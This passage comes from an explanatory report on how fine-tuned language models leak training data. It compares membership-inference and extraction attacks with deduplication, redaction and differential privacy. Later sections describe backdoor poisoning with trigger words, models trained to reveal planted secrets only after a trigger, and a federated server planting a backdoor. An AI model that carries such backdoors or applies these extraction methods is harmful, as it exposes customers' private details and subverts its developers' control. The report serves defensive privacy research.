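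*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 across six datasets. The table compares this attack with the attacks on OLMo 2. The studies used different models and data, so fine-tuning explains only part of the difference.

| Training stage and attack | Source | AUC | Members caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
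| Late pretraining, no reference model | Banaei and colleagues | 0.52–0.57 | At most 1.6% |
| Late pretraining, reference model retrained from the public recipe | Banaei and colleagues | 0.745 | 3.7% |
| Late pretraining, near-perfect reference model | Banaei and colleagues | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuning, with a reference model | *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* | 0.826 on average | 19.8% on one dataset |

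Attacks without a reference model did poorly even on fine-tuned models, with AUCs of about 0.6. But if the company fine-tuned an open model, an attacker may already have a reference, because anyone can download the original. That reference may not be very good, though. When Banaei and colleagues used the public version of OLMo 2 from before its final stage of training as the reference, the AUC was only 0.603.

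The attacker may also have a short list of likely customers, which makes each positive result more reliable. If a tenth of the people on the list are in the training data, and an attack catches 19.8% of them at a false positive rate of 1%, about 69% of the people it flags will be in the data. If it catches only 3.8% of them at the same false positive rate, as in late pretraining, that share falls to about 30%.

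Fine-tuning can also expose the contents of records. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four models with 1 or 2 billion parameters, then prompted each model with the text that preceded each one. Without privacy protection, two models revealed at least half of the items that appeared ten times in the data. A third model reached that level at 50 appearances, and the fourth never did. Ten appearances is not many for a phone number in an email signature, since a regular customer may have emailed the company dozens of times.

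## Do deduplication and redaction reduce leakage?

Deduplication, which removes extra copies of the same text, makes a model much less likely to repeat that text if the software finds the copies. It does not protect a secret that appears only once. Redaction, which removes or disguises personal details, can protect such a secret, but only if the software detects it.

### How software finds copies

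Comparing every pair of documents in a large dataset would take far too long, so developers use shortcuts. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) described two that developers still use.

Exact-substring matching finds passages that recur word for word, even in otherwise unrelated documents. The software joins all the documents into one long string, takes every suffix (the text from each position to the end) and sorts the suffixes alphabetically. Suffixes that begin with the same passage end up next to each other, so the software only has to compare neighbours. When two neighbours share at least their first 50 tokens, it deletes the shared passage from one of the documents.

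Near-duplicate matching compares whole documents and catches those that differ in a few words, such as form letters to different people. The software splits each document into overlapping runs of five words and measures how many runs two documents share:

J = (runs found in both documents) / (runs found in either)

To avoid calculating J for every pair, a method called MinHash turns the runs into hashes and keeps a small sample for each document. Documents with enough matching samples become candidates. With the settings Lee and colleagues chose, the chance that a pair becomes a candidate is

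1 − (1 − J²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The chance that two documents are flagged as candidate duplicates is 99.5% when their Jaccard similarity (J) is 0.8, 30% when J is 0.7 and less than 2% when J is 0.6. A slower comparison then checks each candidate pair. It confirms them as duplicates if their edit similarity, which is based on how many tokens would have to change to turn one document into the other, is above 0.8.

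Lee and colleagues ran both methods on C4, a public web dataset whose makers had already removed many duplicates. Exact matching still found repeated passages that made up 7.2% of the tokens, and near-duplicate matching flagged 3.0% of the documents. One 61-word promotional passage appeared more than 60,000 times.

A growing dataset is harder to deduplicate because every new document might match an old one. *FOLD* (2026) describes a system that checks documents as they arrive and compares each only with its most likely matches. The company with the customer assistant adds new emails every few months, so it would need to do something similar on a much smaller scale.

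### Why models memorise repeated text

Each time a model is trained on a passage, it becomes a little more likely to generate that passage, and this likelihood grows faster than the number of copies. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated passages that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as passages that appeared once.

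They did not establish the cause, but arithmetic may explain part of it. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small increases multiply. If repetition raises the probability of every token from 80% to 90%, a 50-token passage becomes about 360 times as likely.

To test deduplication, Lee and colleagues trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the original C4 and others on deduplicated versions. Kandpal and colleagues later ran different tests on two of these models, as did Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. The table compares the model trained on the original data with the one trained on data deduplicated by exact-substring matching.

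| Test | Source | Original data | Deduplicated data | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of freely generated tokens that belonged to copied passages | Lee and colleagues | 1.93% | 0.14% | 14 times |
| Different training passages in a million generated samples | Kandpal and colleagues | 1,427,212 | 68,090 | 21 times |
| Share of passages completed correctly from their real beginnings, for text with fewer than 35 copies in the original data | Carlini and colleagues | 3.6% | 1.2% | 3 times |

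All three results come from the same pair of models, so they are weaker evidence than three separate experiments would be. The last reduction is probably smaller because the test was harder. A model that rarely produces a passage unprompted may still complete it when someone supplies the beginning.

The models trained on deduplicated data predicted new text at least as well as the original model, even though their dataset was smaller. However, Lee and colleagues warn that deleting repeated passages may remove the attribution from a quotation but leave the quotation.

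Carlini and colleagues found that deduplication did not reduce leakage of passages with more than about 100 copies in the original data. They suspect that the software missed some of the copies.

Deduplication barely weakened the best membership inference attack in tests by Kandpal and colleagues. The AUC of that attack, which used a reference model, fell from 0.88 to 0.87, while the AUCs of two simpler attacks fell from 0.86 to 0.68 and from 0.76 to 0.67. The attacks tried to pick out memorised passages from text the models had generated. The deduplicated model generated far fewer such passages, but Kandpal and colleagues suggest that those few were unusual and therefore easier to recognise.

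### Near copies that filters miss

The benefit almost disappeared in a later test on Pythia, a family of open models trained both with and without deduplication. Nasr and colleagues estimated how many different memorised passages an attacker could eventually extract. Deduplication lowered the estimate by 5% for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and by almost nothing for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. With deduplication, memorised text rose from 0.45% to 0.58% of the smaller model's output. Nasr and colleagues attribute the small improvement to coarse deduplication. Pythia's developers removed near-identical documents, but not paragraphs repeated across otherwise different documents.

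Finer matching can also miss leakage, because models learn a passage from altered copies of it as well as exact ones. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) planted made-up 100-token passages and altered copies of them in the training data of four small models. They measured how well a membership inference attack recognised the original passages, and worked out how many exact copies would have had the same effect.

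| Change to each copy | Value of one altered copy, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| Whole passage paraphrased by an LLM | 0.13–0.34 |

Ten copies of a text, each with a tenth of its tokens changed, add about as much to memorisation as six exact copies. Extraction tests gave similar results. Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. Paraphrases added less to memorisation than copies with 15 tokens replaced by random words.

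Near copies easily evade a filter that looks for 50 identical tokens in a row. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) found in *Mosaic Memory* that changing four evenly spaced tokens in a 100-token passage was enough to get past it. Such variants also occur naturally. In the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, almost 30% of repeated passages had at least one near copy that differed by four tokens or fewer.

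SlimPajama, a public dataset, contains many near copies even though its makers removed half of the original data as duplicates. For passages with 1,000 exact copies, Shilov and colleagues estimated that there were another 4,000 or so near copies that differed by at most 14 edits. Removing every 50-token match would still leave about 2,500 near copies within 20 edits. They extrapolated from 5% of the dataset and chose heavily repeated passages, so a typical passage will have far fewer near copies. Much of the repeated text is harmless, such as Wikipedia articles about French communes that follow one template.

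Private text can build up in the same way when a developer trains on conversations. Ntumba (2026), in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, gives the example of colleagues who ask a chatbot to improve an email, some slides and a set of talking points about one confidential project. No two of their prompts match, so a filter for exact copies would keep them all. But memorisation depends mostly on wording, so the risk is much greater if the colleagues paste in the same sentences than if each describes the project in their own words.

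Developers could set the filter to remove matches as short as 20 tokens. This would catch more near copies but also delete common phrases and leave gaps in useful documents.

### How repetition affects fine-tuning

The November 2026 experiments by Noor and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for a company that fine-tunes on its own records. The table shows the share of planted email addresses and phone numbers that each model revealed after three passes over the fine-tuning data without privacy protection.

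| Model | 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.8% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

Each column covers a different set of items, and some sets might have been easier to memorise. The researchers therefore trained Gemma 2 on the same 50 items at each level of repetition. The extraction rate rose from 0% with one copy to 36% with five and 98% with 50, which confirms that repetition caused the increase.

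These results make a strong case for deduplicating fine-tuning data, but a model can still leak items that appear only once. In a separate set of runs, the researchers chose the training settings that gave each model the best ordinary performance. Gemma 3 leaked about 30% of the items that appeared once, although the figure varied widely between runs. The other three models leaked between 0.3% and 7.4%. A company therefore can't assume that one copy is harmless without testing the model it has trained.

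The test may also overstate how easy extraction is elsewhere, because part of the fine-tuning taught the models to pick out personal details from text and repeat them, which most assistants don't need to do.

### How redaction works and what it misses

Redaction software first has to find the personal details. It can use simple patterns to find items with a regular format, such as email addresses and many phone numbers. For names and places, developers use named-entity recognition, in which a model trained on labelled examples marks the words in each category.

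The software then deletes or replaces what it has found. The safest replacement is an identical blank for every item, but this removes the most information. A label such as "name" or "location" preserves the sense of the sentence. A consistent code for each person preserves more, because a reader can tell that the customer who complained in March wrote again in June. But an attacker can also gather everything about one code and work out who the person is.

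Detection of personal information is never complete, so redaction leaves some behind. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) cites tests on medical records in which recognition software found 97% of names but only 80% of the numbers that identify care units. At those rates, redacting an archive with 100,000 mentions of names and 10,000 such numbers would leave 3,000 mentions of names and 2,000 numbers.

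Lukas and colleagues attacked versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that they had fine-tuned on court cases, company emails and reviews of healthcare facilities. They conclude that redaction reduces the leakage of personal details but doesn't prevent it. Tests like this can still overstate how well redaction works, because the researchers used recognition software to decide what counted as a personal detail, and a name that such software misses may escape both the redaction and the count. Shilov and colleagues (2026) cite further work in which models trained on redacted text remained vulnerable to privacy attacks.

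Redaction also makes the data less useful. On the court cases, it raised the model's perplexity about as much as training with differential privacy did. Lukas and colleagues warn that more aggressive redaction drastically harms the model. An assistant trained on text with customers' names and towns blanked out will learn less about how to write to a customer.

Removing every name may still leave people identifiable. Lukas and colleagues cite an estimate that sex, date of birth and postcode together single out between 63% and 87% of the US population. A complaint from "the only dentist in the village, who broke her wrist in March" contains no name or number, but a neighbour could tell who wrote it. The publicly available tools for recognising personal information that Lukas and colleagues surveyed did not mark complex descriptions like this.

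An attacker who obtains a redacted document can also ask the model to fill in the blanks. If the document reads "On 23 May, [blank] went into hospital", the attacker can compare the probability the model assigns to each candidate name. This can work if the software failed to redact the name in another document about the same event. Redaction leaves most of each email intact, so a membership inference attack can still use the remaining text.

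### Removing some personal data can expose other data

Redacting the most exposed records can make other records easier to extract. In 2022, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues described a "privacy onion effect" in image classifiers. When they removed the training examples most vulnerable to membership inference and retrained the model, examples that had previously seemed safe became vulnerable. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues found a related effect in language models. After they removed some people's details and retrained the model, it could reveal other people's details that it had not revealed before.

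This is probably because memorisation depends on how a record compares with the rest of the data. Once the most unusual records are removed, the next most unusual stand out more. A developer who finds 50 leaked phone numbers, deletes them and retrains should therefore repeat the whole leakage test instead of checking only those 50, because the new model may leak the numbers of people who were not at risk before.

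### Leaving the data out

Data minimisation means collecting, keeping and training on only what the task requires. It is the most reliable of these controls for an individual record, since a model can't memorise text that it wasn't trained on. Lee and colleagues say that bank passwords and medical records should never be in training data, and that deduplication is not enough to remove them.

The company could do a lot of this without recognition software. Its assistant needs to learn how staff answer questions, so the company could train on the replies and leave out attachments, signatures and quoted messages. It could also exclude whole categories of email, such as medical complaints, and delete old emails it no longer needs. This reduces what a thief could steal as well as what the model could reveal.

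Minimisation can also remove data that the assistant needs. Without the customers' questions, it would have to learn from answers alone, and without the medical complaints, it would handle such complaints badly. Minimisation also cannot remove details that the downloaded model has already memorised from the web. The text that Nasr and colleagues extracted from ChatGPT included a real person's email signature, with contact details.

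### A signature that appears 200 times and a code that appears once

Suppose one regular customer's email signature appears 200 times in the company's archive. The signature is 25 words (45 tokens) long and includes a mobile number. Another customer gives her burglar alarm code in a single email so that an engineer can get in.

Without any controls, the mobile number is at serious risk of leaking. In the experiments by Noor and colleagues, models revealed between 46% and 100% of the planted items at 50 copies, the most they tested. The company should assume that anyone who types the first lines of the signature may get the number. The alarm code is much safer, with an extraction rate below 1% in the main experiments, but Gemma 3 reached 30% under other settings, so a low rate isn't guaranteed.

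Standard deduplication could easily miss the signature. At 45 tokens it is too short for a filter that looks for 50, unless the words around it also match. Near-duplicate matching won't help either, because the emails are about different things. Two 150-word emails each contain 146 runs of five words. If they have only the signature in common, they share 21 of these, so

J = 21 / (146 + 146 − 21) ≈ 0.08

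which is far below the level at which the software would compare them. The company could lower the minimum match to 30 tokens, or use a tool that recognises where a signature begins. If either method leaves only one copy, the mobile number becomes about as hard to extract as the alarm code. The code itself gains nothing, because it has no copies to remove.

If a detector finds 97% of phone numbers and its mistakes are random, it will miss about six copies of a number that appears in 200 identical signatures. That may be too many, since two of the four models in the fine-tuning experiments revealed 16% and 47% of the items with five copies. In practice, the detector will probably treat identical signatures alike and find nearly all of them or nearly none. A company can limit this risk by redacting first and then deduplicating with a short minimum match length, so that at most one unredacted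 copy remains. This order also helps with form letters, because letters that differ only in a name become identical once the name is redacted.

The alarm code would probably survive redaction. It is a four-digit number with no standard format, so software that looks for names, addresses and phone numbers is unlikely to flag it. A person reading the email would notice it at once, but the company can't afford to have someone read several years of emails. Training only on staff replies would keep the code out of the training data if the company also removed the quoted messages and no employee had repeated the code when confirming the engineer's visit.

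## What does differential privacy guarantee, and what does it cost?

Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any single unit of its training data, whatever the attack. Unlike redaction, it doesn't depend on software recognising what is private, so it could protect a customer's burglar alarm code even if nobody at the company knew the code was in the training data. But the guarantee weakens quickly when a text appears several times, and models trained this way retain fewer facts. It also gives no useful guarantee against an attacker who plants 250 poisoned documents.

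### The definition

Suppose the company could train its model twice, once on the whole email archive and once without one particular email. Private training involves random choices, so each run could produce many different models. Differential privacy requires every outcome to be almost as likely without the email as with it. Formally, a training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one privacy unit and any set S of possible models,

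Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here the privacy unit is one email. If epsilon (ε) is 0 and delta (δ) is 0, the email makes no difference. If epsilon is 2, no outcome can be more than about 7.4 times as likely with the email as without it, apart from a small allowance set by delta.

Delta has to be tiny. A company that published one random email from an archive of 100,000 would satisfy the definition with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of 1/100,000, even though it had exposed someone's entire email. According to *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), delta is usually set well below 1/n, where n is the number of individuals in the data.

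The same work describes two useful properties. Developers can track how privacy losses accumulate, so two training runs on the same emails, each with an epsilon of 2, have a combined epsilon of at most 4. The guarantee also holds however anyone queries or alters the finished model, unless they go back to the data.

### How DP-SGD works

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary training takes a batch of examples, works out the change that each would make to the model's parameters (its gradient), and applies the average. DP-SGD picks each batch at random and adds three steps:

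1. It clips each example's gradient to a maximum length. If the maximum is 1, a routine email with a gradient of length 0.8 keeps its full influence, while an unusual complaint with a gradient of length 5 shrinks to 1.
2. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise, in proportion to the maximum length, before it updates the model.
3. It keeps a running total of the privacy spent. In practice, developers choose a target epsilon and work out in advance how much noise they need for the planned number of updates.

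The noise obscures a single example but not a pattern that many examples share. Each of the 100,000 training updates to Google's VaultGemma, an open model with 1 billion parameters, used about 518,000 text sequences (VaultGemma Team, *VaultGemma*, 2025). In any one direction, the noise added to each update was typically about 0.6 times the most that one sequence could contribute, so a thousand sequences pushing the same way could easily outweigh it. Choosing batches at random further protects individual sequences, because an attacker doesn't know which updates used them.

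In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) advise developers to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they would without differential privacy. Large batches require a lot of computation. Google's team trained on 2,048 specialised chips and shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to make room for bigger batches. The company can't follow this advice very far. If it fine-tunes in batches of 1,000 emails, the same noise has about 500 times as much effect on the average as it did in VaultGemma's training.

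### What an epsilon of 2 allows an attacker to do

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S be the set of models for which an attack calls the email a member. The chance that a model trained with the email falls into S is the true positive rate (TPR), and the chance for a model trained without it is the false positive rate (FPR), so

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With an epsilon of 2, no attack with a false positive rate of 1% can identify more than about 7.4% of members. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the limit is 0.74%.

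A positive result can therefore multiply the odds of membership by at most 7.4, ignoring delta. If a tenth of the people on an attacker's list are members, at most 45% of the people the attack flags will be members. To reach the 95% precision that Jebreel and colleagues require, the attacker would need a list on which at least 72% of the people were members.

At higher false positive rates, the limit is weak. With an epsilon of 2, an attack could identify 88% of members while wrongly flagging 12% of non-members. With an epsilon of 8, which several fine-tuning studies use, an attack could identify almost every member at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures are upper bounds, and real attacks usually fall well short of them.

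Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, give a matching limit for extraction:

chance of extraction ≤ e^ε × (chance of guessing without this record) + δ

The chance of guessing a secret has to account for everything the attacker knows from elsewhere, including from other documents in the training data. An attacker with one guess at a random four-digit alarm code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting it right. If the code appears in one email and epsilon is 2, access to the model can raise that chance to about 7 in 10,000. With 100 guesses, the chance is 1% without access to the model and up to 7.4% with it. Short secrets are less safe than long ones at the same epsilon.

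### Why copies weaken the guarantee

At an epsilon of 2, removing one copy of a text from a dataset can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e². Under the standard bound, removing five copies can change it by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, the same as removing one copy at an epsilon of 10. At a false positive rate of 1%, that bound allows a true positive rate of 22,000%, so it does not limit the true positive rate, which can never exceed 100%.

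Che and colleagues showed that the standard bound is slightly too pessimistic and worked out the exact one. The table gives both bounds for membership inference and the standard bound for extracting a random nine-digit number in one guess. All three use VaultGemma's epsilon of 2. The standard bounds also include its delta of about one in nine billion, but the exact bound does not.

| Copies | Total epsilon | Highest TPR at 1% FPR, standard bound | Highest TPR at 1% FPR, exact bound | Highest chance of extracting the number |
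|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 1 in 130 million |
| 2 | 4 | 55% | 55% | 1 in 18 million |
| 3 | 6 | No limit | 94% | 1 in 2.4 million |
| 5 | 10 | No limit | 99.9% | 1 in 45,000 |
| 10 | 20 | No limit | Over 99.99% | About 1 in 2 |

The exact bound makes no practical difference at five copies. The last column shows that the guarantee can still protect a record's contents after it has stopped hiding whether the record was in the dataset. A long random number remains hard to extract at five copies because the attacker starts with so little chance of guessing it. Delta also grows with the number of copies, and by 13 copies it exceeds 1 in the standard bound, which then no longer guarantees any protection, even for the contents.

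The privacy unit determines what counts as a copy. For VaultGemma, the unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A phone number that appears twice in one sequence has the same protection as one that appears once, but a long document split across four sequences counts as four units. The developers also sampled some documents up to seven times, and those repeats count as separate units under the guarantee, so the total epsilon at seven copies is 14.

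Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting whole users when it is clear whose data is whose. If the company protects each email separately with an epsilon of 2, the regular customer's mobile number, which appears in 200 emails, has a total epsilon of 400. If it protects each customer instead, an epsilon of 2 covers all 200 emails together. The company must then know who sent each email and limit each customer's total influence, so it learns less from its most frequent correspondents. The customer's number could still leak through emails from other people who quote it. Deduplication helps with either choice because it reduces the number of copies.

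### VaultGemma's two memorisation results

VaultGemma's developers tested it for memorisation on about a million samples drawn evenly from different parts of the training data. They gave the model 50 tokens from each sample and checked whether it produced the next 50, exactly or with at most a tenth changed. It never did, while every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some memorisation.

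Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, ran a similar test on text that models were more likely to have memorised. They used 100-token passages that appeared at least five times in the Pile, a public dataset. They removed passages with repetitive endings and those whose openings had more than one continuation in the dataset, which left 14,460. The table shows how often each model completed a passage when given its first half.

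| Model | Differentially private? | Exact completions | Completions with fewer than 10% of tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | Yes | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | No | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | No | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | No | 13.6% | 21.2% |

These results are compatible with the developers' finding because the two tests sampled different text. Most passages in a random sample probably appear only once or a few times, and the guarantee is strong for those. For a passage that appears five times, total epsilon is 10, and many of the passages that Diwan and colleagues chose may have had far more copies. The results don't show a fault in the mathematics or in Google's training run.

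These results are weaker evidence about how much differential privacy helps with repeated text. VaultGemma's exact memorisation rate was 30% lower than Gemma 2 2B's, but Gemma 2 2B has about twice as many parameters, and larger models memorise more. Llama is closer in size but was trained on different data. Google hasn't published VaultGemma's training data, so Diwan and colleagues counted copies in the Pile instead.

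Diwan and colleagues also sent VaultGemma 200 prompts that asked for contact details and contained a common first name. Two of the answers matched real people. In one, the model gave a council employee's name, his correct employer and an email address that exists. It also gave a phone number, but the researchers could confirm only the country code.

These matches, like the details Sivashanmugam obtained from Llama 3.2, don't prove memorisation, because the model could have guessed a common name and a standard email address format. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm memorisation without the training data. Even if the model did memorise the employee's details, they may have appeared on many pages, in which case the guarantee would hardly apply.

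### What the model loses

VaultGemma's developers estimate that it performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate it is when it writes at length. They asked models to write Wikipedia articles, then used another LLM to split each one into claims and check them against the real article. The first three rows of the table come from VaultGemma's developers and the last two from Ramesh and colleagues.

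| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Easier science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Correct claims in articles about science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |
| Correct claims in articles about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |

Privacy doesn't explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 is also a newer design. Gemma 2 2B trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma and scored 50.3% on the science articles and 49.4% on the AI articles, but like Gemma 3, it is a larger model than VaultGemma. More strikingly, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 on the science articles. Those articles date from after 2020, so VaultGemma had probably trained on them and GPT-2 couldn't have.

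DP-SGD causes this loss of facts because it suppresses details that appear in only one sequence, whether or not they are private. Sinha and McKenna say that VaultGemma essentially doesn't learn a fact found in only one sequence, but can learn one found in many.

A model trained with differential privacy may need many repetitions to learn a fact. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes over the data. Without privacy, a pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With an epsilon of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. With an epsilon of 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times in total. These runs used only 30 different facts, so there was little other data to spread the noise over. A run as large as VaultGemma's would need fewer repetitions, so these results are a better guide to what a company with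 a small archive might face.

Models trained with differential privacy may make up what they failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise added during training spreads a model's predictions over more possible next words, and they think this makes false statements more likely. For example, an assistant trained this way on the company's emails might learn the tone of a good reply but invent the returns policy.

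### Private fine-tuning

A company that downloads a model can apply DP-SGD to fine-tuning alone, which costs much less than private pretraining. The guarantee then covers only the company's own data. Anything the model memorised in pretraining remains, as VaultGemma's developers warn. Private pretraining likewise doesn't protect data added later in ordinary fine-tuning. In experiments by Noor and colleagues, VaultGemma leaked email addresses and phone numbers added this way.

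Recent tests show that private fine-tuning can reduce leakage well below the guaranteed limit. Che and colleagues fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter model on up to eight copies of each planted secret, with epsilons from 0.05 to 16. They found no measurable memorisation in any of the 28 private settings and extracted none of the secrets. Without differential privacy, their memorisation score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.007 with one copy to 0.552 with eight. *LLM-CEG* (2026) reports that membership inference success hardly changed between epsilons of 0.5, 2 and 8, and cites another study that found the same.

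It would be risky to conclude from these experiments that a loose epsilon is good enough. They tested particular attacks, and a better one might succeed at an epsilon of 8, which the theory allows. An epsilon of 0.5 would rule out much of that possibility.

The results are less clear on real medical text. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on German hospital discharge summaries with epsilons between 2 and 8. Differential privacy cut one measure of leaked names by more than 60%, the largest reduction of any method they tried. That measure counts any name that occurs anywhere in the data, so a name the model guesses can count as a leak. In one version of the test, Llama produced 1,940 such matches before fine-tuning and 1,604 after ordinary fine-tuning. The private models also sometimes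 repeated themselves, which may have lowered the count for reasons unrelated to privacy. Training was unstable, and results varied a lot between runs.

Differential privacy can remove the benefit of fine-tuning along with the leaks. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. On AI topics that were new to the model, fine-tuning without differential privacy raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. With an epsilon of 16, the share reached 33.8%, and with an epsilon of 8 it was 31.6%, no better than before fine-tuning. On science topics, private fine-tuning kept about a third of the improvement. It didn't damage what the model already knew from pretraining.

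Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, found much the same on student essays and clinical cases. Differential privacy reduced memorisation to the level of a model that had never seen the data, but only by losing most of the gains from fine-tuning. They argue that DP-SGD limits the influence of every example with a large gradient, whether it contains a private detail or a difficult pattern the model should learn.

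Their alternative is to train two models on separate halves of the data. When one model predicts a word much more confidently than the other, it has probably memorised something specific to its half, so a penalty discourages this. The method removed most of the memorisation with little downside, but it has no formal guarantee, and the researchers haven't tested it against an attacker who adapts to it.

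Other researchers are trying to provide guarantees with less loss of performance. In *DP-SelFT*, Dong (2026) reports that a substantial performance gap remains even when developers train only a small add-on to the model. The method narrows this gap by using privately generated synthetic data to select what to fine-tune, so repeated trials don't use up more of the privacy budget. In *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026) use a guarantee other than differential privacy. They combine the predictions of two fine-tuned models so that the result stays close to both, and prove limits on extraction under certain assumptions. They saw no loss of performance. The approach relies on at least one of the two models being safe for any given prompt, so a secret that both have memorised could still leak.

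### Memorisation without extraction, and the reverse

A developer who finds a strict epsilon impractical may rely on leakage tests instead. Che and colleagues built models that show a single test can mislead. In one experiment, they trained a model so that each secret was hidden among 256 almost equally likely endings. A membership test detected the secrets perfectly, but an attacker with 16 guesses recovered only one secret in 16. In another, they fine-tuned models to reveal a secret only after a trigger. The models revealed the secret at least 98% of the time after the trigger but never when prompted with the text that came before the secret in the original record, so a standard extraction test would have passed them.

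Differential privacy limits both kinds of leak because its bound applies to anything computed from the model. But a document that repeats the secret after a trigger adds another copy of it, which weakens the protection.

Guessable secrets cause the opposite error, where a test seems to reveal a leak that isn't there. With a simple private release at an epsilon of 1, Che and colleagues "extracted" an easily guessed canary 41% of the time without contradicting the guarantee. They extracted a canary with 1,024 equally likely values only 1% of the time. A company checking a supplier's privacy claims should therefore plant long random strings rather than plausible names or dates.

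### Does differential privacy stop poisoning?

Because DP-SGD limits the influence of every example, it also defends against poisoning by a single document. If a model would show the attacker's behaviour with a probability of 0.1% without that document, training with it at an epsilon of 2 can raise the probability to at most about 0.74%.

The argument about copies also applies to attackers who poison many documents. The documents needn't be identical, because the bound depends on how many units the attacker controls. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tested. At an epsilon of 2 per document, the total epsilon for 250 documents is 500. The bound then allows the attacker's chances to rise by a factor with 218 digits, so it rules out nothing. To keep the total at 2, the developer would need an epsilon of 0.008 per document, about a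 sixth of the strictest setting that Che and colleagues tried.

Without a useful guarantee, the only way to find out whether an attack works is to run it. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) did this in *AMULET* with Llama 3.2 3B, which they fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted a meaningless trigger into some of the 67,349 training examples and gave those examples the label they wanted the model to produce. The table shows the attack success rate.

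| Poisoned examples | Without differential privacy | Epsilon of 8 | Epsilon of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Differentially private training (DP-SGD) almost eliminated the backdoor at 67 poisoned examples but gave no useful protection at 3,367. It lowered accuracy by up to 2 percentage points at an epsilon of 8 and up to 7.6 at an epsilon of 1. In the same setting, a filter that deletes out-of-place words from the training data and the model's input held the attack success rate at about 7–8% however many examples the attacker poisoned, and lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Unlike DP-SGD, the filter has to detect the trigger, so it works only if the trigger looks odd.

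Waheed and colleagues say the pattern arises because the guarantee weakens as the number of poisoned examples grows. This fits the direction of the results but not their size, since the guarantee already provides no meaningful protection against 67 examples at either epsilon. Clipping may account for more of the effect. Making epsilon eight times smaller barely changed the attack success rate, and an earlier analysis the researchers cite attributes the benefit to clipping alone. They also cite work in which private models were easier to poison than ordinary ones. The experiment is good evidence that DP-SGD can weaken a small poisoning attack on a classifier, but it doesn't show whether DP-SGD would weaken an attack that uses 250 poisoned documents in an LLM's pretraining data.

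*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) tested noise against a different attacker, the central server in federated learning. The server tried to reconstruct participants' data from their updates and used what it recovered to plant a backdoor. Noise in the updates made the reconstruction less accurate and the model less useful, but the backdoor remained. The noise was too light to count as practical differential privacy, so the result is little evidence of how stricter settings would perform.

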